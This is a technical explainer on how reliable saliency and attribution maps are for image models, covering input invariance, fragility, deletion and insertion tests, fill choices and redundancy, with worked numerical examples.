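Software can store a pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0 without changing the picture. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) use this fact to test saliency maps. They add a constant to every input and adjust the model's bias, the fixed number it adds to its weighted sum, so that the output stays the same. The map should then stay the same too, a requirement they call "input invariance".

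Two pixels are enough to show the effect. Take the linear model $S=2x_1+x_2+b$ with input (1, 3) and $b=0$, then add 1 to both pixels and lower the bias by 3:

| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 3) | (2, 4) |
| Bias | 0 | −3 |
| Output | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 3) | (4, 4) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | (2, 3) | (4, 4) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of black | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |

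Gradient times input gives the second pixel more credit for one model and both pixels equal credit for the other, although the two models treat every picture identically. Integrated gradients has the same problem when its baseline is zero.

Kindermans and colleagues found this pattern in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps on both scales. The maps differed for gradient times input, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output backwards through the network. SmoothGrad did not help, because it inherits the sensitivity of the underlying method.

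Using black as the baseline on both scales keeps the shift from changing the integrated gradients result. If black is 0 on the original scale, it is 1 on the shifted scale, so the difference between picture and baseline is (1, 3) on both. A baseline of 0 on the shifted scale would correspond to −1 on the original scale, which is darker than black.

The repair works only if the baseline changes along with the data. Kindermans and colleagues also added a checkerboard pattern instead of a single constant, but they still set the black baseline to the lowest value anywhere in the dataset, and the checkerboard showed up in the maps. In the two-pixel model, adding (4, 0) gives the input (5, 3), and a bias of −8 keeps the output at 5. The lowest value in the data is still 0, so the map becomes (10, 3). Shifting the baseline by the same pattern, to (4, 0), restores the original map, (2, 3).

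The test is arguably too strict for judging the methods themselves. Gradient times input measures contributions relative to zero, and the shift changes what zero stands for. The scores (2, 3) add up to 5, the difference between the original model's output and its output at zero. The scores (4, 4) add up to 8, the corresponding difference for the shifted model, whose output at zero is −3. Both maps are correct, but they make different comparisons. The test is fair for people who receive a finished heatmap, though, because they rarely know how the software stored the pixels and would not expect it to matter. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data in a standard way, which removes this shift, but they note that this does not guarantee reliable maps under other changes. Passing the test is also weak evidence of faithfulness, since guided backpropagation passes it but fails the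 test in which the model is scrambled.

### Changes too small to see

The constant shift altered the model as well as the picture. Other experiments change only the picture, so slightly that a person cannot see the difference. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, made such changes to 512 ImageNet photographs that a classifier had labelled correctly. The labels stayed the same and the model's confidence hardly changed, but the maps could change substantially. In one example, a deliberately chosen change moved the highlight from a trailer truck to the cloud above it. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, also found that imperceptible changes could alter maps in this way, and Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, found the same for CLIP heatmaps.

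Even undirected noise changed which pixels scored highest. When Ghorbani and colleagues moved every pixel randomly up or down by 8 on a scale of 255, the map's 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average. This held for gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a related method that also uses a baseline. Chance would give about 2% for a 224-by-224 image. The low overlap overstates the visible change, because random noise did not substantially change the maps' overall shape. In noisy maps, many neighbouring pixels have similar scores and easily swap places in the ranking. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the distance the map's centre of mass moved was a better guide to the change people perceive.

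The reason lies in the shape of the output as a function of the pixels. If $\delta$ is a small change to the picture, the gradient changes by approximately

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives and describes how sharply the output surface curves. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network, the surface can bend sharply without rising or falling much, and the map turns with it. A picture also has a very large number of pixels, and many tiny changes can add up. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore expected larger images to be more fragile, and the maps for the much smaller images of the CIFAR-10 dataset did prove harder to disturb.

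The function $S=\max(x_1,x_2)$ is an extreme case because its gradient changes abruptly where the two inputs are equal. At (1.00, 0.99) the gradient is (1, 0), and at (0.99, 1.00) it is (0, 1). Each input changes by only 0.01 and the output stays at 1.00, but all the credit moves from the first input to the second.

Smoothing rounds off the crease. The same function can be written as $x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, and Dombrowski and colleagues propose replacing each ReLU in a network, for the purpose of computing the map, with the softplus function:

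$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

A smaller $\beta$ gives a gentler bend. With $\beta=10$, the gradient in the example moves only from about (0.52, 0.48) to (0.48, 0.52). Dombrowski and colleagues derive a limit, proportional to $\beta$, on how far a map can move, and by lowering $\beta$ they could recover the original map from a manipulated picture. SmoothGrad worked about as well but needed much more computation. The two methods are closely related, and for a one-layer network they are equivalent if SmoothGrad averages over enough copies with suitable noise.

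Smoothing slightly changes the function that the map explains. In the example, the smoothed function returns about 1.06 instead of 1.00. Giving each input roughly half the credit is still more useful here than giving all of it to whichever is 0.01 larger, but the description of the map should include the smoothing.

### Noise, compression and movement

Everyday edits matter more to most users than specially chosen ones. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing medical AI, compares heatmaps of X-ray images across radiation doses and rotation angles, and recommends checking any method for consistency first. The model's output needs checking even before that, because an edit that seems harmless to people can still change it. Compression removes fine detail, a crop removes part of the scene, and a rotation can leave empty corners. A detector of AI-generated images may even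 respond to the file format.

These edits can greatly reduce accuracy. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, report that the accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, fell from 80.3% on ordinary ImageNet pictures to 72.6% after cropping and 67.7% after rotation. For the newer ConvNeXt-B, it fell from 83.8% to 78.1% and 75.4%. *DAVE* (2026), by contrast, describes vision transformers as fairly stable over a broad range of rotations. But it tests different models and reports the median and middle half of the changes in probability, which can stay small even if a minority of pictures change a lot. It also found that noise changed the output of one transformer, ViT-B/16, more than that of another, DeiT-III. The analyst therefore has to check the output for the specific model and picture being studied.

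Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, measured the maps themselves for a ViT-B/16 classifier, using only pictures whose predicted class survived the edit. They compared the brightest region, about a quarter of the picture, before and after. These are the average IoU values for 49 photographs of school buses:

| Edit | LeGrad | Rollout | Chefer and colleagues | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
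|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Stronger noise | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 10% darker | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Shift of 4 pixels | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

LeGrad is a gradient method designed for vision transformers. Two unrelated regions of this size would have an IoU of about 0.15, so integrated gradients scored not far above chance after a shift of only four pixels. Results for 43 photographs of beagles were similar. With so few pictures, small differences between methods mean little, but the gap between LeGrad and integrated gradients is large for every edit.

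The selection of pictures also matters. Pictures were excluded if JPEG compression changed their predicted class, which removed 9 of the 43 beagles but only one of the 49 buses. In the remaining pictures, the logit for the predicted class may still have changed. If a map explains that logit, part of the change in the map could reflect a real change in the output.

Shifts are difficult for this vision transformer because its patches are 16 pixels wide. A four-pixel shift changes what each patch contains, and a map with one score per patch cannot move by a quarter of a patch. Results from Tredowicz and colleagues' own method suggest that the grid's spacing matters. The method runs the model on sixteen shifted copies of the image to build a grid with four-pixel spacing. Its IoU on the buses was 0.91 for a four-pixel shift, which matches the spacing, but only 0.74 for a two-pixel shift.

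A stable map can still be a poor explanation. Tredowicz and colleagues also replaced each highlighted region with pixels from another picture. For rollout, this changed the predicted class of 9% of the buses, compared with 6% when they replaced an area of the same shape elsewhere. For integrated gradients, the least stable method in the table, the figures were 58% and 21%. LeGrad was both stable and effective, with 78% and 3%. Rollout did somewhat better on beagles, with 33% and 17%. Stability alone is still a bad way to choose a method, because a blob fixed in the centre of the frame would score a perfect 1 under noise, compression and darkening.

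For CLIP, Calixto (2025), in *Quantifying Explanation Sensitivity in CLIP*, a bachelor's thesis, compared nine methods on 5,285 pictures. The edits were small changes chosen to raise the image-text similarity, so they are not a test of ordinary noise, and the target output did not stay constant. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the measure:

| Method | Rank correlation | SSIM | Top-100 overlap |
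|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.655 to 0.615 | 0.56 to 0.52 | 0.185 to 0.152 |
| Rollout | not among the top three | 0.731 to 0.705 | 0.186 to 0.133 |
| RISE | below 0.01 | about 0.39 | about 0.002 |

Grad-ECLIP had the best rank correlation, but raw attention had the best SSIM, which fell from 0.877 for the smallest edit to 0.868 for one eight times as large. Calixto points out that a high SSIM may come from static maps that don't show what is specific to the picture.

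The overlap of the top 100 pixels is very sensitive to small changes here. One patch of this CLIP model covers 256 pixels, so in an enlarged patch map, the 100 brightest pixels may all lie around a single peak. If another patch becomes slightly brighter, the overlap can drop to zero while the rest of the map barely changes.

Calixto found an overlap of only 0.002 for RISE even after the smallest edit, which is the average overlap between two random sets of 100 pixels from a 224-by-224 map. RISE's random masks may explain some of this, because two runs on the same unedited picture can also differ, especially with too few masks. Any method with a random component needs to be rerun without an edit to measure how much of the instability comes from the method itself.

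### When the map is right to move

The check assumes that if the output is the same, the reason for it is the same. This is true for a model that is exactly invariant on every picture, including pictures with parts covered. Two equal outputs are not enough to establish it, because different evidence can produce the same number.

Suppose a classifier's "motorcycle" logit is the larger of two signals, one from the motorcycle and one from the road. In the original photograph the signals are 3.0 and 1.0. A small shift changes how the scene falls on the patches, and they become 1.0 and 3.0. The numbers are made up, but covering each object in turn shows what a faithful map would have to do:

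| | Original logit | Logit after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing covered | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Motorcycle covered | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Road covered | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The model now relies on the road instead of the motorcycle, so the map should highlight the road. A map that still highlighted the motorcycle would pass the stability check but be wrong about what the model is using.

Jiao and colleagues argue that real models do switch evidence when a picture is transformed, and that a faithful map should show the switch. In one of their examples, shifting a photograph moved the Grad-ECLIP highlight from a motorcycle to the road. A map alone cannot establish that the model switched evidence, but their training experiment makes it plausible that some instability comes from models. For a ViT-B/16 classifier, the overlap between highlighted regions before and after a horizontal flip was 0.14, on a version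 of IoU that penalises large regions. Training the model to rely on corresponding regions in the original and transformed pictures raised the overlap to 0.27 and lowered accuracy by only 0.28 percentage points. Two earlier training methods, which make gradient-based maps agree, left the overlap at 0.14 and 0.13. However, 0.27 is still low, and the improvement is partly expected because the new training directly rewarded consistent regions.

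Ghorbani and colleagues also point out that a gradient map measures the model's sensitivity at one exact input, so it can be correct both before and after an imperceptible change. In that case the fragility comes from the network. The gradient is then a valid measurement, but it does little to help a user who wants to know which object mattered, because each map holds for only one of two pictures that look identical.

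To find out why a map moved, the analyst can cover the old and new highlighted regions one at a time, in both versions of the picture, and compare how much the target output changes. If the old region mattered before the edit and the new one matters after it, the shift in the map was correct. If the same region matters in both versions, the attribution method is more likely to have caused the shift.

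## Removing the highlighted region

Covering one region at a time can explain why a particular map moved. To score a whole map, researchers remove regions in the order the map ranks them and record how quickly the target output falls. If the output depends mainly on the top-ranked regions, most of the fall should come early.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, developed a version of this test for colour photographs. In their example of why it is needed, a map that covers a handwritten 3 evenly looks sensible but does not show what separates a 3 from an 8. A more useful map highlights the middle bar and the gap on the left, where an 8 would have another stroke. A removal test measures what affects the classifier's output, without anyone having to mark the right answer by hand.

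### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test divides the picture into patches and ranks them by their scores in the map. The analyst replaces the top-ranked patches with a fill, such as plain grey, runs the model and records the target output. The analyst repeats this with the next patches until the whole picture, or a set share of it, has been replaced. Plotting the output against the share replaced gives a curve, and a small area under it is a good result.

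AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, summarises the same run as the mean fall in output:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big(S\big(x^{(0)}\big)-S\big(x^{(k)}\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the original picture, $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ removal steps, and $L$ is the number of steps. A large value is good. Researchers usually average the value over many pictures.

The insertion test starts from a blank or heavily blurred picture and restores the patches in the same order, so a large area under the curve is good. Petsiuk and colleagues, who introduced this test with RISE, preferred a blurred start because patches pasted onto a plain canvas have sharp edges that can affect the output by themselves.

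For a generative vision-language model, researchers usually record the log-probability of the original answer, keeping its words fixed while the picture changes. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) rescale this number so that the original picture scores 100 and a blank one scores 0. Other researchers count how often the answer changes, which is easier to interpret but misses drops in confidence that don't change the answer.

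### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a "dog" score of 0.90, and each patch of a 4 by 4 grid contributes a fixed amount to it. The numbers are made up. Each cell shows the patch's contribution, with its rank in the map in brackets:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 (12th) | 0 (3rd) | 0 (9th) | 0 (16th) |
| Row 2 | 0 (8th) | 0.30 (1st) | 0.20 (4th) | 0 (10th) |
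| Row 3 | 0 (11th) | 0.20 (2nd) | 0.10 (5th) | 0 (13th) |
| Row 4 | 0 (14th) | 0 (6th) | 0.10 (7th) | 0 (15th) |

The map is good but not perfect, since it ranks an irrelevant background patch third. Removing two patches at a time gives these scores, next to the average for random maps:

| Patches removed | This map | Random maps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
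| 6 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The area under the deletion curve is 0.14 for the map and 0.45 for random maps. The AOPC over all eight steps is 0.72 for the map and 0.45 for random maps. A perfect ranking would have an area of 0.12, so the misplaced background patch increases the area by only 0.02.

A random map is also easy to beat here, because the dog is near the centre. Flipping the map from left to right still gives an area of only 0.17, and a blob over the four central patches gives 0.16.

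Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) use a stricter control for captions in *WISH*. To study whether a model already uses the image of a horse when it writes the "a" in "a horse", they remove the region highlighted for that "a" and measure how much the log-probability of "horse" falls. They then subtract the average fall from removing the regions highlighted for the other articles in the caption, so a method that gives every word the same map, such as a central blob, scores zero.

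For this classifier, the insertion test adds no information beyond the deletion test. Restoring the patches in the map's order gives an area of 0.76, which is 0.90 minus the deletion area. When contributions are additive, the insertion area can always be calculated from the deletion area in this way. The two tests' results can disagree only if regions interact or the tests use different fills.

### Choosing the fill

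An image file cannot have missing pixels, so the removed ones have to be replaced with something. Grey is the simplest choice. It is easy to reproduce and wipes out all texture, but it adds hard edges and removes little from an object that is already grey. A black fill has a similar problem with the handwritten 3. If the background is black, covering the gap on the left with black changes nothing, although the gap is part of the evidence that the digit is a 3. The mean colour of the dataset is much like grey in practice, but it has the advantage of being in the middle of the values the model normally receives.

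Blurring the region avoids hard edges and keeps the rough colours of the scene, so the result looks more like a photograph. But it can leave evidence behind, since a blurred orange is still round and orange, and a clear blue sky hardly changes. A deletion test that uses blur could therefore make the sky look unimportant even if the model depended on it.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, instead use a generative model to fill the hole with content that fits the rest of the picture. They want to estimate

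$$p(c\mid x_{\setminus r})=\mathbb{E}_{x_r\sim p(x_r\mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[p(c\mid x_{\setminus r},x_r)\big]$$

where $c$ is the class, $x_r$ the content of the removed region and $x_{\setminus r}$ the rest of the picture. This is the average probability of the class over everything that could plausibly have been in the region.

Filling a region with grey tests how the classifier's output changes when the region's content disappears, while a generated fill tests how much the region adds to what its surroundings already suggest. If we remove a dog's head, a good generator may paint in another dog's head, and the classifier's output will hardly change. This shows that the head was predictable from the body, not that the classifier ignores heads. The result also depends on the generator, which makes errors of its own.

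Chang and colleagues compared six ways of filling removed pixels: the mean colour, blur, random noise, the average of nearby pixels, and two neural networks that complete images. They used each fill to make maps for a ResNet classifier. They then removed pixels from 1,533 correctly classified ImageNet photographs in the order given by each map, using the stronger of the two networks to fill the gaps. With maps made using either network, removing fewer pixels produced the same fall in the log-odds of the class than with maps made using the other four fills.

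The best maps were made with the same network that filled the gaps in the test, which probably helped them, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. But maps made with the other network or with nearby pixels also beat those made with mean colour, blur or noise, so using the same network for both steps does not explain the whole result. Occlusion maps can have a similar advantage. If grey squares are used both to make the map and to test it, making the map already measures much of what the test scores.

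### When the damage lowers the output

A photograph with grey squares is unlike those in a typical training set, so training did not determine how the model should respond to it. The squares' edges can activate early filters that normally respond to the outlines of objects. An ImageNet classifier also has 999 other classes, and Chang and colleagues point out that there are many ways to raise the probability of one of them. Raising it lowers the probability of the right class even if the evidence for that class is intact.

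The usual check is to remove a random region of the same size. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) does this for a vision-language model on V\* Bench, which asks about small details in large pictures. Accuracy was 83.8% with the full picture, 77.7% after random masking and 36.5% after masking the regions with the most attention. General damage to the picture could explain the 6.1-point drop but hardly the 47.3-point drop.

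*AnswerMap* (2026) compares several methods in this way. Its own method cuts the picture into horizontal and vertical strips and asks the model about each strip separately, for example whether it contains a certain truck. A cell's score is the "yes" probability of its row multiplied by that of its column. To test a map, the experiment removed the 8 highest-scoring cells of an 8 by 8 grid and repeated the question. These are the percentages of correct answers that changed for Qwen3-VL-4B. TextVQA asks about text in pictures, and GQA about objects and their relations:

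| Region removed | TextVQA, grey | TextVQA, blur | GQA, grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 54.0 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 49.0 | 18.2 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 36.8 | 36.5 | 17.1 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 | 19.3 | 3.0 |
| Attention rollout | 9.5 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Random | 8.2 | 8.7 | 4.5 |
| Random, outside all the maps' regions | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Rollout barely beat random removal on TextVQA, and both attention maps did worse than it on GQA. A random region sometimes covers the evidence by chance, so the last row is a better estimate of how often damage alone changes an answer. Even that estimate may be too low for highlighted regions, because a grey square over an object can do more damage than one over a blank wall. The effect also depends on the question, and random removal changes answers about false claims of absent objects much more often than answers about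 true claims of present ones.

Grey and blur fills gave almost the same results on TextVQA, probably because both make small text unreadable. The choice of fill can still matter, since switching from blur to mean colour reversed a ranking in another experiment.

### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to remove less of the image. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) concentrates on small removals, before large masks and unnatural fills dominate the result. But a test limited to small removals does not evaluate the rest of the ranking, and it may stop before removing enough to affect the output.

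Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in 2019. They replaced the top-ranked pixels in every training and test picture with a fill, trained a new network on the altered pictures, and measured its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on pictures containing the fill, a loss of accuracy should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar input. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, but two methods that combine gradients from noisy copies of a picture did.

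Retraining takes a lot of computation, since testing ten methods at five removal levels requires fifty training runs before any repeats. It also replaces the model that the map was supposed to explain. If the original network identified dogs only by the head, a retrained one can learn to use the tail. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) excludes ROAR from its framework because ROAR changes the model instead of comparing one fixed model's responses to different inputs. ROAR measures how much information about the class remains in the pixels, which is useful for studying a dataset but does not show whether a map explains a particular network.

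The shape of the removed region can also reveal what was in it. If a map traces the outline of a dog and grey replaces everything inside it, the hole is shaped like a dog, and a retrained network can learn to recognise that shape. Rong and colleagues identified this problem in 2022 and proposed ROAD, short for "remove and debias". ROAD replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the hole harder to see. It does not retrain the network, and Rong and colleagues reported that it cut computing time by up to 99%. The fill works best for scattered pixels. In a large hole, it produces a smooth patch that still looks unnatural.

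Another approach is to run the deletion test twice, removing the most important patches first in one run and the least important first in the other. Samek and colleagues already used both orders. In the 4 by 4 example, the second run gives an area of 0.76, and subtracting the first run's area leaves 0.61. For random maps, this difference averages zero whatever fills the removed patches. If each grey square lowers the output by the same amount wherever it is, the subtraction cancels that effect.

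Blücher and colleagues developed this idea in 2024 to separate the quality of a ranking from the choice of fill. They scored how far each fill took pictures outside the range the model could handle and combined the two removal orders into one measure. With 40 fills, the combined measure ranked attribution methods much more consistently than either order alone. The subtraction assumes that the damage cancels, but it does not when the damage is worse on objects than on background.

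*NAS-PO* (2026) uses a simple form of the two-way test to evaluate a training method. The test removes the 15% of patches with the highest attention, then separately the 15% with the lowest, and takes the difference between the rates at which answers change. The difference was 0.31 for the new training method and 0.13 for a standard one. Because the two models were trained differently, the larger difference may mean that the new model relies on fewer regions, not that its attention is a better explanation.

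### Two dogs

Even a perfect fill leaves the problem of redundancy. Suppose a photograph contains two dogs, and a classifier gives these probabilities for "dog":

| Visible in the picture | Output |
|---|---|
| Both dogs | 0.95 |
| Only the left dog | 0.94 |
| Only the right dog | 0.94 |
| Neither dog | 0.10 |

In an image with two dogs, removing either dog alone lowers the output by 0.01, so an occlusion map built from these two results suggests that neither matters. Removing both lowers the output by 0.85, so together they supply nearly all the evidence. The single-dog measurements are correct, but each shows only what one dog adds while the other is still in the image.

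Insertion gives a different result. Adding the left dog to a picture without dogs raises the output by 0.84, and adding the right one afterwards raises it by only 0.01. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley method does, gives each dog 0.425. These scores add up to 0.85, but they don't show that either dog alone would have been enough.

A deletion test can still detect the dogs' effect on the output if it removes regions cumulatively and the map ranks both dogs high. The output drops sharply once the second dog is gone. But if the map highlights only the left dog, or the test stops after removing only enough pixels to cover one dog, the output stays at 0.94 and the map appears to have failed.

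Whether a map of the left dog alone is faithful depends on what we take it to claim. Shanklin and colleagues set out two common measures for a highlighted region $R$:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=S(x)-S(x\text{ without }R),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=S(x)-S(R\text{ alone})$$

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the output depended on the region, while low sufficiency is good because it means the region alone can produce the output. The left dog scores 0.01 on both, so its comprehensiveness is very poor and its sufficiency is excellent.

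Another map highlights only the two heads. If the output is 0.50 without the heads and 0.60 with only the heads, comprehensiveness is 0.45 and sufficiency is 0.35. This map therefore scores better than the map of the left dog on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues show that these two measures can rank maps in opposite orders, and that each can also conflict in this way with a third measure, which compares predicted with actual changes in the output.

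A similar problem to the two-dogs example seems to occur in real vision-language models. According to *AnswerMap*, Song and colleagues found in 2026 that the faithfulness of visual attention varies from input to input, and that often no attended region is individually necessary. An image with two objects that are each sufficient for the answer would produce this pattern, as would a question that gives away its answer, because the model could then rely on the text alone. An average faithfulness score over a dataset could therefore combine images where the attention map is faithful with others where removing any single region is uninformative.

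*Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) replaced the attention scores in selected layers of the language model with fixed patterns or random noise. Performance did not fall, and sometimes it improved. The model still had access to the image's content, so this does not show that the patches themselves were redundant. But if random attention scores work as well as the real ones, a map of the real ones may not reliably show what those layers needed.

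The direct way to find redundancy is to remove regions together. An 8 by 8 grid has 2,016 pairs of cells, so testing all of them is usually impractical, but an analyst can easily test a few visible objects alone and in combination. An analyst can also show regions by themselves, as AnswerMap does with its strips. On TextVQA, AnswerMap did only slightly better than occlusion in the deletion test, and with three other models the gap was less than one percentage point. Text in a photograph often appears only once, so redundancy may have been uncommon in TextVQA.

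### How far the scores agree

In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues examined faithfulness scores with reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. They tested whether a score ranks attribution methods in the same order on different images, and whether different scores produce the same ranking. The scores were often unreliable in both respects. Shanklin and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the scores do not measure the same notion of fidelity.

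Newer results for generative models show similar disagreement. Gong and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on 1,000 COCO photographs with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. After removing or adding 15% of the pixels, they obtained these scores on their scale from blank (0) to original (100):

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 59.45 | 14.39 |
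| ATTN-LRP | 64.22 | 12.10 |
| Attention rollout | 71.57 | 0.03 |
| Raw attention | 78.90 | −0.08 |
| TAM | 79.33 | 23.54 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.44 | 2.47 |

ATTN-LRP is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, and TAM uses the last layer's image tokens to make a map for each generated word. TAM ranks best on insertion but second worst on deletion. Across the methods in the table, the rank correlation between insertion and deletion is only 0.14.

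After 15% deletion, most of the photograph remains, and redundant evidence can keep the model's output high. After 15% insertion, the image is still almost blank, and a method scores well if it quickly restores something recognisable. The results also depend on the share of pixels deleted or inserted. At 5%, every method's insertion score was close to zero, so the test could hardly distinguish them. At 30%, ATTN-LRP narrowly overtook TAM.

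Results also differ between studies. Rollout beat raw attention in Gong and colleagues' deletion test, scoring 58.48 against 73.50 at 30%. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which also tests vision-language models, found the opposite. Lower is better in both tests, and its deletion areas at 30% were 0.901 for rollout and 0.723 for raw attention. The models and pictures may have contributed to the reversal. The studies also differ in their insertion tests, where *GLIMPSE* adds patches to a blurred picture and Gong and colleagues add them to a blank one, but that cannot explain a reversal in the deletion test.

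GLIMPSE also scored maps of where people look, which it treats as an approximation to an ideal explainer. These maps scored better than raw attention, with a deletion area of 0.589 and an insertion area of 0.502 (0.249 for raw attention). This suggests that the model used many of the regions people look at. But human attention shows which regions seem plausible to people, so a map that is faithful to the model could still score better.

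Shanklin and colleagues argue that some of this disagreement would remain even if every measurement were perfect, because "faithful" does not specify which changes to the input matter, what response counts as evidence for a map, or how to combine the results. Those choices need to be justified by how the map will be used. Someone looking for every region that influenced an output needs a high comprehensiveness score, while someone who wants a small region that is enough to produce the output needs a low sufficiency score. This argument is convincing for the two dogs, but less so for reversals caused only by the fill, which look more like measurement error.

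### What a good deletion score supports

A good deletion score supports the claim that, for the given model, target output and fill, removing the map's highest-ranked regions lowers the output more than removing an equal area chosen by a trivial control. The claim is stronger if it holds for several fills and in both removal orders. A good score does not show that the map highlights all the evidence, or that the model used the evidence sensibly. For example, if a classifier recognises frisbees by the lawn around them, a map that highlights the lawn should score well.

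The score also tests only the order of the patches. In the 4 by 4 example, we could double all the map's scores, or change them to any other numbers in the same order, and the deletion area would still be 0.14. To test the sizes, one can use the third measure that Shanklin and colleagues discuss, called infidelity:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(M\cdot I-[S(x)-S(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a change subtracted from the image, $M\cdot I$ is the fall in output that the map predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. If a map predicts that removing the most important patch will lower the output by 0.60 and the output falls by 0.30, the squared error is 0.09, but a deletion test would not detect the mistake.

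Most published scores are averages over hundreds of pictures, and Tomsett and colleagues' results are a reason not to apply them to a single heatmap. It is better to judge a single map by running the removal test on its own picture and comparing the result with controls on that picture. If removing the highlighted region changes little, the map may be wrong, other regions may supply the same evidence, or the model may not need the picture at all. Blanking the whole picture helps to identify the last case, because if the output still stays the same, no map over the image can explain it.

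## Adding, removing or replacing an object

A deletion test removes the regions that a map ranks highest, so it reveals little about regions the map overlooks. The analyst can avoid this problem by choosing the region first. Suppose an editor adds a dog to a photograph of an empty beach and changes nothing else, and a classifier's "dog" logit rises from 1.0 to 5.0. The new pixels must have caused the rise, so a useful map of the edited picture should highlight the dog. A good edit also leaves a picture that looks like an ordinary photograph, unlike one with regions covered by grey squares.

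Some highlighting outside the edit can still be correct, because the edit explains the difference between two outputs, while an ordinary map explains one. The sea may account for the output of 1.0 before the dog was added, and the classifier may respond more strongly to dogs on beaches than to dogs in kitchens.

The test also works only if the edit changes the model's output. If the logit stays at 1.0, a map that highlights the new dog is marking something that made no net difference, however sensible the map looks. The logit may also stay unchanged if the beach already had a dog on it, because the second dog can be redundant.

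### From the edit to a score

The analyst edits the image, saves a mask of the pixels the edit was meant to change, and runs the model on the original and edited images. If the output differs by more than it does between repeated runs on the same image, the analyst computes an attribution map for each image, using the same target output, and compares the maps on the same colour scale.

| | Map changes inside the edit | Map changes mainly elsewhere |
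|---|---|---|
| Output moved | What a faithful map should usually do | The method may be wrong, or the edit changed how the model uses the rest of the picture |
| Output did not move | The map responds to something with no net effect | The pair is a poor test of the map |

Comparing the maps before and after the edit can distinguish an attribution map from a trivial control such as a centred blob, which is identical for both pictures, but not from an edge map, because a new object adds new edges. The edited picture's map and the controls also need to be scored against the mask. Suitable metrics include average precision, the share of positive relevance inside the mask, and the pointing game, which checks whether the map's highest point falls inside the mask.

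*Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues, 2021) trains a generative network to turn pictures of one class into another, and keeps a pair only if the classifier gives the new class a score of at least 0.8. To test a map, it copies the highlighted pixels from the original into the edited picture and measures how far the original class's score recovers. Suppose a classifier's "zebra" probability falls from 0.95 to 0.05 when the network replaces the stripes with a plain coat. If copying back the top 5% of pixels raises it to 0.65, and a random 5% raises it only to 0.10, the map has found pixels that matter. The replacement pixels are better than a grey fill because they come from a complete picture of the other class, although the copied patches can still leave seams.

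They also adapt integrated gradients to the pair by using the original picture as the baseline. Every pixel the edit left unchanged then gets a score of exactly zero, just as black pixels do with a black baseline. The map therefore always lies inside the edit, whatever the classifier does, so only a test like the copying one, not overlap with the mask, can show whether the map is good.

### Training a model to depend on a known feature

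Researchers can build an edit into the training data instead of waiting to see whether a model reacts to it. BAM, a benchmark that Yang and Kim published in 2019, pastes objects into scenes and trains two networks on the same pictures, one to name the object and one to name the scene. The object's pixels should matter more to the first network. Trivial controls such as an edge map or a centred blob show no difference in this comparison, because they are the same for both networks.

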